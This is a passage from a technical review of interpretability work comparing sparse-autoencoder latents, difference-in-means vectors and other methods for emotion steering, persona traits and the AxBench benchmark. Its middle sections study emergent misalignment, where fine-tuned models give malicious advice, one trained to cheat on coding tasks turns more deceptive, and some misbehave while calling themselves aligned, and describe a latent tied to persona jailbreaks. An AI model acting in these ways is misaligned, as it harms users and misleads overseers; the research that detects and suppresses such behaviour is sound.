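Steering needed a much smaller selection. The fear subspace in Gemma had 986 latents, and Wu and colleagues reduced it to 45 with non-negative matrix factorisation. They put the latent values for up to ten fear words in a matrix A, with one row per word and one column per latent, and approximated it as

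A ≈ W H

where no entry of W or H is negative. Each row of H is a pattern of latents that tend to be active together, and W gives the strength of each pattern in each word. They kept the latents with the largest weights in the most important patterns, and added all their decoder directions with equal weight:

x′ = x + c(d₁ + d₂ + … + d₄₅)

The result is a single concept direction, used like a difference-in-means vector. Unlike that vector, it has 45 parts that a researcher can look up individually.

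In a test of the vectors, each model wrote a sentence around each of 400 neutral words, and a separate classifier scored the emotion in the sentences. As the strength c increased from 0 to 20, the score for the intended emotion rose steadily for all six emotions tested, in both models. The scores for other emotions and for neutral text generally fell.

These results show that the vectors work, but the study has no steering baseline either. The number of latents seems to depend heavily on the setup. After tuning for each emotion, the vectors averaged about 40 latents in Gemma and about 4 in Llama, so 45 is not a count of the separate ideas that make up fear.

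The evidence for the less common emotions consists of a few example answers, and not all of them match the intended emotion. When steered towards amusement, Gemma described a customer who had missed a limited-edition product as "Disappointed, but trying to stay optimistic". When steered towards confusion, it portrayed a Nobel Prize winner describing overwhelming loneliness. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that steering is not yet consistent across all 26 emotions, especially at high strengths.

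### Choosing latents by what happens without them

Shu and colleagues used a stricter selection. They gave seven Gemma and Llama models 9,870 short texts whose writers had reported what they felt, and asked which emotion each text implied. They took the highest-scoring of six emotion words as the model's answer. They recorded the residual activations at the last prompt token, just before the answer, and encoded each layer's activations with that layer's SAE.

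For each emotion, they first removed latents that were active on less than 1 percent of the texts, and kept the 10 percent with the highest average value on texts with that emotion. Next, they set each remaining latent to zero and measured how much the score of the emotion word changed. Some latents affected all six words about equally, so the last step measured how specific the effect was. If wₑ is a latent's effect on emotion e, its share is

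pₑ = |wₑ| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₆|)

and the normalised entropy of the six shares is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₆ ln p₆) / ln 6

The entropy H is 0 for a latent that affects only one emotion word and 1 for a latent that affects all six equally. The researchers split the latents into low-entropy and high-entropy groups and kept the low-entropy group. Finally, they removed the strongest latents together, in sets of up to 30, and selected the smallest set beyond which removing more latents did not increase the effect.

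This left an average of 251 latents per model and SAE setting. The table gives averages over the eleven settings. An effect of 1 means that removing the latent changed the emotion word's logit by 1.

| Emotion | Number of latents | Effect per latent |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 34 | 1.04 |
| Surprise | 34 | 1.10 |
| Anger | 40 | 0.56 |
| Joy | 56 | 0.51 |
| Sadness | 56 | 0.38 |
| Disgust | 72 | 0.28 |

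Fear and surprise are concentrated in a few strong latents, while disgust is spread over about twice as many weak ones, though this partly depends on the SAE. Shu and colleagues tried SAEs with two levels of sparsity on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B. With one, fear had 20 latents with an average effect of 2.07, and disgust had 34 with an average effect of 0.66. With the other, fear had 103 latents and disgust had 112, and the average effect was smaller for fear than for disgust.

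### Disgust and anger

Disgust and anger shared more latents than any other pair of emotions. Their average Jaccard index, the number of shared latents divided by the total number of distinct latents in the two sets, was 0.12. For sets of 40 and 72 latents, that means about 12 shared latents. The overlap may have been larger before selection, because the entropy step removed latents that affect many emotions.

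Even the separate latents tended to be active on the same texts. Across texts, the average activation of the disgust latents correlated with that of the anger latents at 0.48, and the correlation for joy and surprise was 0.30. Some of this overlap probably comes from the texts, since people who describe something disgusting are often angry about it too. Shu and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effect of ambiguous labels from that of a weakness in the models.

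Patching gives more direct evidence. The researchers took the values of one emotion's latents from a text expressing that emotion and copied them into the model's run on a text expressing another. Fear latents were the most successful at changing the model's answer to their own emotion. Disgust latents were the least successful and often changed the answer to anger instead. Ablation showed a similar difference, with the removal of fear latents flipping the largest number of correct answers and the removal of disgust latents the smallest.

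The effects were largest near the end of the model. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the selected latents flipped fewer than 20 percent of correct answers at the earliest layers, compared with up to about 80 percent at the last layers. Shu and colleagues interpret this as emotional information gradually consolidating into a few latents. Some late latents may instead represent that the model is about to output the word "fear", rather than the fear described in the text. The prompt always asks for an emotion word next, so this experiment can't easily distinguish the two explanations.

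Many of the 251 latents also seem to carry the same signal at successive layers, so it would be a mistake to count them as separate concepts. After removing the latents at one layer, the researchers restored the selected latents at the next layer to their original values. This recovered 73 to 105 percent of the lost score for fear and 51 to 75 percent for disgust, depending on the model.

### Scaled latents against emotion vectors

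Shu and colleagues next tried to improve the models' answers by making some latents stronger and others weaker. They learned one multiplier sᵢ for each selected latent. If the reconstruction error is left in place, this amounts to

x′ = x + (s₁ − 1)f₁d₁ + (s₂ − 1)f₂d₂ + …

The multipliers were trained on 400 labelled texts per emotion, using the cross-entropy loss for the correct answer, while the model was kept fixed. The method uses labels twice, first to select the latents and then to scale them.

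Shu and colleagues used emotion-vector steering as their baseline. Each vector was the difference in mean activations between texts with the emotion and all other texts, scaled to length 1. They learned a strength for each vector and used the layer that did best on validation data. The baseline was therefore also fitted to the task, but it had only six adjustable numbers, all at one layer. The SAE method had one adjustable number for each selected latent, spread over many layers. They report an average of 251 selected latents across all eleven SAE settings, but the average for the seven settings used for steering was 168.

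The table gives F1 scores averaged over the seven models. A model gets a high F1 only if it finds most texts with an emotion and seldom assigns that emotion to other texts. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the six emotions. Few-shot prompts include some solved examples. The researchers did not train on the EmoEvent dataset.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Disgust | Surprise | Macro-F1 on EmoEvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
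| No change | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Few-shot prompting | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Emotion vectors | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Scaled latents | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

On the main dataset, scaled latents beat emotion vectors in all seven models, but the emotion vectors achieved more than half of the improvement with a small fraction of the adjustable parameters. Surprise alone accounted for about half of the remaining gap.

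On EmoEvent, the emotion vectors did better than the latents in five of the seven models and tied in one. The main dataset may favour the latents, because Shu and colleagues describe selecting them across the whole dataset and mention a split into training and test texts only for the steering stage. The test texts may therefore have influenced which latents they kept, a problem that can't affect EmoEvent. On XED, a second outside dataset, scaling the latents raised macro-F1 from 0.43 to 0.49. In Gemma 2 9B, it reached 0.52, against 0.50 for emotion vectors.

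The result is good evidence that adjusting the latents improves emotion recognition, but only weak evidence that SAE latents are better than directions from labelled activations. The latents also had the advantage that their effect depended on the text. A multiplier does nothing when its latent is inactive, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector for every text and so mostly corrects a general bias towards some answers. A comparison with emotion vectors at every layer, or with the same number of randomly chosen latents, would have been more informative.

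Scaled latents have a clearer advantage in side effects. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better, hardly changed with scaled latents. With emotion vectors, it rose from 11.2 to 16.5 in the base version of Gemma 3 12B and from 34 to 61 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, but barely changed in the two Gemma 2 models and Llama. Scaling the latents also left scores on four general benchmarks unchanged.

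Two further tests suggest that the improvement doesn't depend only on the wording of the texts or the prompt. After the researchers removed texts containing words or phrases closely tied to one label and balanced the emotions, scaling the latents still raised macro-F1 from 0.54 to 0.65. With three other prompts, scaling improved the scores of six of the seven models but lowered that of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B from 0.64 to 0.61.

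### Steering vectors from a few readable latents

Gerlach (2026), in *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders*, a master's thesis at the University of Cologne, made readability part of the method. The labelled data were about 5,000 Reddit comments covering the same six emotions. For each emotion, Gerlach ranked the latents of one late layer by

score = f⁺(m⁺ − m⁻) / m⁺

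where m⁺ and m⁻ are the latent's average values on comments with and without the emotion, and f⁺ is the share of comments with the emotion on which it is active. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix then gave the five tokens it promotes most. GPT 5.2 read these lists for the top 50 latents and picked a small set that fitted the emotion without repeating each other. The steering vector is a weighted sum of their decoder directions. One latent in the joy vector promotes "happy", "happiest" and the Spanish "feliz", and another promotes "glad" and "flattered".

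The test used 19 writing prompts with instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The scores below are the harmonic mean of a classifier's rating of the intended emotion and another model's rating of fluency, so a vector scores well only if both ratings are high. "Tuned" scores use the best strength for each case, and "fixed" scores use one strength throughout.

| Steering vector | Llama, tuned | Llama, fixed | Gemma, tuned | Gemma, fixed |
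|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected latents, one layer | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Difference-in-means, same layer | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Difference-in-means, all layers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

At the same layer, the selected latents did considerably better than difference-in-means. Disgust was an exception, since difference-in-means began to produce it in Gemma at lower strengths than the latents did. When applied at every layer, difference-in-means did nearly as well as the latents with tuned strengths and better than them with a fixed strength. The all-layer version would be the safer choice for someone who can't try many strengths for every use.

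The emotion scores may favour the latents, because Gerlach chose the latents for the words they promote and a classifier can respond to those words. When steered towards fear, Gemma generated a loving letter to parents that mentions the "scary heights" they had climbed for their child. The classifier gave this letter a fear score of 0.98.

Selecting latents by the words they promote can give different results from selecting them by what activates them. Gerlach also ran the method on the 500 concepts that AXBENCH provides for this layer of Gemma, each based on a description of one latent. The method included that latent in its steering vector for only 31 of the 500 concepts. It scored 0.351 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.140 for steering with the described latent and 0.158 for difference-in-means. This suggests that a latent that activates on a concept is often not the best one for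 steering the model to produce it. All three scores were far below the 1.072 for prompting the model.

### What one vector per emotion would hide

The models were poor at recognising both disgust and surprise, but apparently for different reasons. Shu and colleagues multiplied all the selected latents for one emotion at a single late layer by the same factor. For disgust, this raised the average F1 from about 0.4 to 0.6 and had little effect on most other emotions, as one would expect if the models detected disgust but gave it too little weight. For surprise, it worsened recognition of nearly all emotions. Surprise latents are often weakly active on texts about other emotions, especially joy, so amplifying them made the model predict surprise where there was none. Learning a separate multiplier for each latent avoided much of this problem and raised the F1 for surprise to 0.47, while learning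 one strength for a surprise vector raised it only to 0.35.

Shu and colleagues also found kinds within some emotions by grouping texts according to which of an emotion's latents they activated. In Gemma 2 2B, one group for disgust was mostly about spoiled food, eating worms and bad table manners, while another included cruelty, violence and irresponsible behaviour. Joy split into shared experiences, and achievements and rewards. Sadness did not divide clearly, since most of its groups were about some form of loss.

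The researchers named the groups by reading examples, and the boundaries are imprecise. For example, people spitting in public appear in the group for moral disgust, and winning a race appears among the shared experiences. Clustering the residual activations directly might have found similar groups, but they would not be visible in a single average vector. A difference-in-means vector for disgust mixes spoiled food and cruelty in proportions that depend on the labelled texts.

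Building a vector from separate latents also makes it possible to leave out unwanted ones. Gerlach computed a difference-in-means vector for positive sentiment from restaurant reviews, and it promoted "delicious" and "tasty" along with "excellent". When steered with it, Gemma compared a meaningful life to a recipe and described a colour by the smell of freshly baked bread. The promoted words revealed the problem, but there was no obvious way to separate food from praise within the single vector. Gerlach then built a second vector from latents and told GPT 5.2 to reject any that concerned food or restaurants. In the examples given, the food theme mostly disappeared, but some of the language of reviews remained. The new vector strongly promoted "recommend", and Gemma's answer about a meaningful life included the claim that everyone defines "highly recommend" differently.

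## Persona traits and emergent misalignment, studied both ways

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of bad examples makes a language model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI each looked inside the model for a cause of emergent misalignment. Anthropic's group computed directions from labelled activations, while OpenAI's compared SAE latents before and after fine-tuning. Both groups described their findings in terms of personas, which are characters or traits a model can adopt across many subjects.

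### A vector from a description

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic studied traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Their pipeline takes a description of a trait and automatically generates prompts that call for the trait and prompts that call for its opposite. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues followed the same protocol with 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, which gave 100 responses per persona. A second language model scored each response for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded responses that failed on either. They averaged the residual activations over the tokens of each remaining response, then computed the difference-in-means between responses with the trait and responses without it. Contrastive activation addition also uses a difference-in-means,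 but this pipeline doesn't require anyone to collect or label texts. It does require a model that can act out the trait and a judge that can recognise it. The instruction also stays in the context while the model responds, so an "evil" vector may partly represent playing a role on request.

### Steering during fine-tuning

The vector can show whether fine-tuning has moved a model towards the trait. If u is the vector scaled to length 1, the shift is

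s = u·(mean activation after fine-tuning − mean activation before)

According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that this shift correlated strongly with how much the fine-tuned model expressed the trait. They also proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines the vectors with gradients to identify more accurately which training examples are responsible for a trait.

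Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to prevent unwanted traits. In preventative steering, the researcher *adds* the trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If the training data is sycophantic and the added vector already makes the model sycophantic, the weights need to shift less towards sycophancy to fit the data. In follow-up experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and Arditi recommended this method because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

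*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on the same two models and a larger Qwen. Fine-tuning without steering brought trait expression to between 89 and 100 percent. The table shows the trait expression that remained at the strongest steering tested. The last two columns give the success rate of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, without and with steering.

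| Model | Sycophancy left | Hallucination left | Harmful requests, sycophancy data | Harmful requests, hallucination data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 77% | 20% → 14% | 72% → 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 95% | 8% → 12% | 61% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 70% | 48% → 48% | 91% → 6% |

Steering only partly prevented the traits, and it hardly affected hallucination in Llama. MMLU accuracy stayed within 2.1 percentage points in every series of runs, which agrees with the earlier recommendation. But the hallucination vector changed the models' response to harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened refusals, and steering may have mostly counteracted that. Some overlap between the two behaviours is plausible, since both involve answering a question the model should decline.

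For sycophancy, results on the safety benchmarks were mixed. The larger Qwen gave slightly fewer harmful answers on one benchmark, but its compliance with unsafe prompts on another rose from 42 to 59 percent. Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes could be noise, but the drops of 39 to 85 points on the hallucination data are too large to dismiss as noise.

Preventative steering can also disrupt training on harmless data. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes training a small Qwen model on maths problems with reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 64 to 94 percent. Accuracy collapsed when an "evil" vector was added during training, although the results depended heavily on the random seed.

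### Ranking latents by the change after fine-tuning

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI started with fine-tuning experiments rather than a named trait. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All of these datasets made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching correct datasets did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

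They used a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token. They had trained it on middle-layer residual activations of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, and they applied it unchanged to the models before and after fine-tuning. On 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, they computed for each latent

Δᵢ = (mean of fᵢ after fine-tuning) − (mean of fᵢ before)

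They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and ranked the latents by it. A latent's activation could rise without causing misalignment, so they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. They took the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and adjusted the steering strength of each so that at most 10 percent of answers were incoherent. They then kept the ten that produced the most misalignment at those strengths.

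### The toxic persona latent

The latent with the largest effect had the tenth-largest rise, so Wang and colleagues numbered it 10. They named it the "toxic persona" latent. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. It activates most strongly on jailbreaks that give the model a new, lawless character. Its highest value in a prompt separated these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. When the researchers used the latent to steer GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character.

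Steering against this latent reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its change in activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this evidence is weakened because nine of the misaligned models had helped determine the ranking. The results on mixtures of good and bad data are more informative. The latent's activation rose when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until the share reached between 25 and 75 percent, depending on the dataset.

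The latent's activity also rose in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive than a comparison model on other tests, so the rise was a useful warning sign. But the latent doesn't respond to every kind of bad behaviour. Brief training on human-written data made GPT-4o somewhat incoherent and misaligned, yet the latent showed little activity.

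Wang and colleagues also found a likely reason why bad advice activates the latent. Adding its decoder direction to the original model lowered the training loss on every incorrect advice dataset and raised it on almost every correct one. Making the model more like this character is therefore a quick way to fit the bad data. Preventative steering uses the same effect. When the direction is already added during training, learning it reduces the loss less.

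Six of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, some of them loosely. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. Steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active latent for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a latent for understatement.

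### Re-training on good data

Misalignment from insecure code was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned model on secure code, and after 35 training steps its misalignment score was 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5 percent, even though the advice was unrelated to code.

Re-training on good health advice only partly reversed the effects of training on insecure code. The toxic persona latent became less active but did not return to its original level, and the model still wrote insecure code more often than the one re-trained on secure code. Good data from an unrelated field seems to suppress the broad misbehaviour more thoroughly than the insecure coding that led to it.

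### What each method requires and finds

| | Persona vectors | Latents ranked by change |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | A trait that someone can describe | A bad behaviour that a grader can recognise, but not the concepts behind it |
| Data | About 100 responses per persona | 136 billion tokens for the SAE, plus models before and after fine-tuning |
| Main cost | Generating and scoring responses | Training the SAE, then steering with up to 1,000 latents |
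| What it says about content | How far the model moved towards the chosen trait | Which latents changed, and what text activates them |

For a trait that someone already suspects, a persona vector takes much less work than OpenAI's method, and it can be ready before fine-tuning starts. But OpenAI's researchers found that sarcasm plays a part in emergent misalignment, which a list of traits would probably have missed. Shortlisting latents doesn't require the 44 test prompts. When the researchers ranked latents using only the fine-tuning examples, the toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents were all in the top 75. They still needed a test of misalignment for the steering step, which limits the method's use in audits for unknown behaviour.

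Wang and colleagues report that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods. But emergent misalignment can be controlled without an SAE. They describe a study in which Soligo and colleagues took the difference in mean activations between a model's aligned and misaligned answers. Adding this vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models more aligned. The SAE's advantage was that it gave clues to what had changed in the model.

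### Breaking a persona vector into latents

The two methods can also be combined. Chen and colleagues used an SAE to break their persona vectors into finer parts, which can show whether a vector for "evil" mixes several kinds of content. But passing the vector through the SAE as if it were an ordinary activation is unreliable. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) tested this on seven vectors from contrastive activation addition, including ones for sycophancy and hallucination. All seven had lengths outside the range of normal activations, so the encoder's bias had too much influence on the result. The same two latents activated most strongly for every vector, and also for a vector of zeros.

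A difference vector has another problem. It can contain *less* of a concept, but a ReLU encoder never gives a negative value. Encoding the individual activations before subtracting avoids both problems. An activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus the reconstruction error e, so averaging over the two sets of responses and subtracting gives the persona vector

v = Δf₁d₁ + Δf₂d₂ + … + Δe

Here Δfᵢ is the difference in latent i's mean value between the two sets, dᵢ is that latent's decoder direction, and Δe is the part of the persona vector that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. The decoder's constant term cancels, and Δfᵢ can be negative. A simpler method is to pick the decoder directions with the highest cosine similarity to v, but this can select latents that were never active in the responses.

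The same equation connects Anthropic's measure to OpenAI's. If Δ now means the change between the models before and after fine-tuning, the shift along a persona vector is

s = Δf₁(u·d₁) + Δf₂(u·d₂) + … + u·Δe

The same shift along the persona vector can therefore come from a large change in one latent or small changes in many. Changes in different latents can also cancel out, and a latent whose direction is at right angles to the persona vector contributes nothing, however much its activation rises.

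### Single latents in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's analysis on four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on *good* advice in the same field, to cancel out changes due to the subject matter. From the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field, they chose about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. The table shows how many of these caused misalignment when used for steering, and the highest misalignment rate they reached with at most 10 percent incoherent answers.

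| Model | Latents tested | Caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Rate after bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 21% |

The strongest Gemma 3 latent responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" character, much like OpenAI's toxic persona latent. Random latents from the same shortlists almost never caused misalignment. In three models, their best rates averaged 0.2 percent or less, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the chosen latents. The chosen latents may have had a small advantage because the researchers tested promising latents at extra strengths, but the descriptions evidently helped identify latents that cause misalignment.

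The size of a latent's rise did not predict its steering effect. A latent's ability to cause misalignment also did not predict whether subtracting it would help a misaligned model. One Gemma 2 latent for megalomaniacal declarations lowered misalignment to about 1 percent in all three fields tested, but the strongest latents in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not work across fields.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful latents, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on this human-written text did not produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents did, at a rate of up to 10 percent in Gemma 3. Pairs based on random documents produced a rate of 4 percent at the same learning rate, so both the content and the form mattered.

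### Causes that a ranking by rise can miss

OpenAI later changed its way of choosing latents. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, sampled aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts from one model. For each answer, they estimated latent i's contribution as

δᵢ = −(g·dᵢ)((x − x̄)·dᵢ)

where g is the gradient of the loss on that answer with respect to the activation x, and x̄ is the average activation over many prompts. This resembles the attributions for Claude 3 Sonnet, but uses the activation's dot product with the decoder direction in place of the latent's value. They then subtracted the aligned answer's δᵢ from the misaligned one's. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations are identical and only the gradients differ.

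With 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on bad health advice, the top 100 latents by this measure included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation. The measure also needs only one model to find candidates. When the researchers repeated the test on a model that sometimes inappropriately endorsed users' beliefs, the same latent ranked first. It is most active on heated political argument, and steering with it produced aggressive, extreme language. Ranking latents for one trait at a time could easily miss this link between malice and excessive agreement.

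Ranking latents by how much they rise also leaves out those that fall. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined these in the GPT-4o models. The latent that fell most responds to explanatory, instructional writing and is most active on the marker that opens an assistant's message. Adding it back reduced misalignment and incoherence to below 1 percent in every misaligned model. Subtracting such latents from the original model often caused little misalignment, so losing the assistant's usual character doesn't seem to be enough without a harmful one to replace it. Vetter and colleagues found a similar latent in Llama, and strengthening it reduced the misalignment caused by training on bad medical advice from 23 to 2 percent.

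### Personas before and after fine-tuning

Both laboratories' explanations assume that the model already has the persona and that fine-tuning makes it more active. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors in saved versions of the open model OLMo-3 7B, and could extract working ones after just 0.22 percent of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but could still steer the finished chat model. The "evil" vector reached its full effect early, while the humour vector had barely emerged by the end. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise extracted persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning, and compared their effects with those of matched random directions.

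The persona that fine-tuning activates can be inconsistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems. Asking a model about itself can therefore miss harmful behavior.

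Correcting one trait can also leave much of the misbehaviour in place. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama 3.3 70B model that gave misaligned answers 41 percent of the time after training on risky financial advice. The training had lowered its honesty score from 56 to 46 percent. Two versions of steering with an honesty vector from the original model raised that score to 75 and 79 percent, but 21 and 24 percent of answers were still misaligned.

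## AxBench: detecting and steering 500 concepts

The direct comparisons between SAE latents and difference-in-means discussed so far covered only a few concepts each. Templeton and colleagues used seven, and the emotion studies used six. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues published AxBench, which compares a dozen methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers: 10 and 20 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, and 20 and 31 in Gemma 2 9B.

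The concepts are automatically generated descriptions of latents from Gemma Scope, the open SAE collection for these models, so each concept has a latent that should represent it. This ought to favour the SAEs, since many concepts a researcher might choose probably have no latent of their own. But if a description is wrong, the SAE's latent is tested on a concept it doesn't represent.

### Training and test texts

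For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive examples by answering instructions and working the concept into each answer. The 72 negative examples are Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions, and are the same for every concept to save money. This gives 144 training examples per concept.

The detection test uses about 72 more texts per concept, including hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept but in another sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative might be a text about a savings bank. A method that detects only the word would score this text too high.

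In the training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a direction computed from them may partly reflect the difference between the two models' writing styles. The test partly controls for this with hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote, but the training data doesn't include any.

### How one zero ruins a steering score

AxBench measures detection by AUROC, averaged over the concepts. For steering, Gemma answers everyday instructions while the researchers add the direction to its activations. Another language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The score is the harmonic mean

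S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and is 0 if any rating is 0.

If an answer is fluent and relevant but never mentions the concept, it gets a 0 for the concept and a 2 for each of the other two ratings. The ordinary average would be 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0. If the answer mentions the concept awkwardly and gets a 1 for it, the score rises to 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. Using the harmonic mean prevents a method from scoring well by ignoring the concept, or by repeating it until the answer makes no sense. It also makes the score very sensitive to whether the judge gives a 0 or a 1.

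The best steering strength differs between concepts, so Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept. They used five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to score the method.

### Results

The table gives averages over the four layers, followed by the steering scores for the larger model. SAE uses the latent whose description supplied the concept. SAE-A uses the latent that best separates the labelled training examples. LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to its activations. For the prompting baseline, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put that instruction before the user's request.

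| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
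| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Full fine-tuning averaged 0.676, but Wu and colleagues tested it only on the smaller model and on 20 concepts.

Difference-in-means, the probe and ReFT-r1 were the best detectors, with no significant difference between them. The described latents did much worse, scoring below even a classifier that only counts words, which had an AUROC of 0.914. The classifier's score also shows that vocabulary is enough to solve most of the detection test, despite the hard negatives. A high AUROC here is therefore only weak evidence that a direction represents the concept rather than the words that usually go with it.

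Any particular concept is rare in real text, so AxBench repeated the test with 3,600 extra negative examples, which left only about 1 percent positive. At layer 10 of the smaller model, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for difference-in-means and from 0.77 to 0.28 for the SAE. Someone searching a large collection of documents with a single described latent would get mostly false alarms or miss most of the relevant texts.

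The methods ranked differently on steering. The probe detected concepts as well as difference-in-means did, but its steering score was less than half that of difference-in-means. This would be expected if a probe's direction often tilts away from the concept's own direction to avoid interference, as in the two-dimensional example with joy and exclamation marks. AxBench doesn't test that explanation directly, but it shows that the gap is common and not specific to the true and false statements that Marks and Tegmark studied.

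In steering, difference-in-means outperformed sparse autoencoders but PCA and the probe did not, so the paper's subtitle, which says that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, is only partly true for this task. The lead of difference-in-means is also smaller than it looks from the averages. With ties counted as half a win, it beat the described latent on 59 percent of concepts overall and on only 52 percent at layer 31 of the larger model. Both methods scored very low. An average of 0.24 is about what a method would get if one answer in eight were perfect and the rest scored 0.

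Prompting was the best way to make the model write about a concept, which is unsurprising for models trained to follow instructions. But prompting doesn't show how the model represents the concept, so this result matters more for controlling models than for understanding them.

### ReFT-r1

The best steering method that adds a single direction was Wu and colleagues' own, ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning. It learns one direction w of length 1 for both detection and steering. The reading at a token with activation x is

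r = ReLU(w·x)

as in a single SAE latent without a bias. During training, the method also adds the direction to every activation in the text,

x′ = x + r̄w

where r̄ is the average of the k highest readings in the text. An optimiser then adjusts w to minimise

−log p(response) + λ(sum of the readings outside the top k)

The first term is small when adding w makes the model likely to write the responses that contain the concept. The second pushes the readings towards zero at most tokens, much like the sparsity penalty in an SAE. After training, the researchers use w like a difference-in-means direction, adding αw with a chosen strength α.

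The probe and ReFT-r1 had nearly equal detection scores, 0.940 and 0.938, but their steering scores were 0.098 and 0.543. This is probably because the probe's loss depends only on the labels, while ReFT-r1's also depends on the model's output. Increasing the steering strength made answers less relevant to the instruction with every method, but at any given level of relevance, answers steered with ReFT-r1 expressed the concept most strongly.

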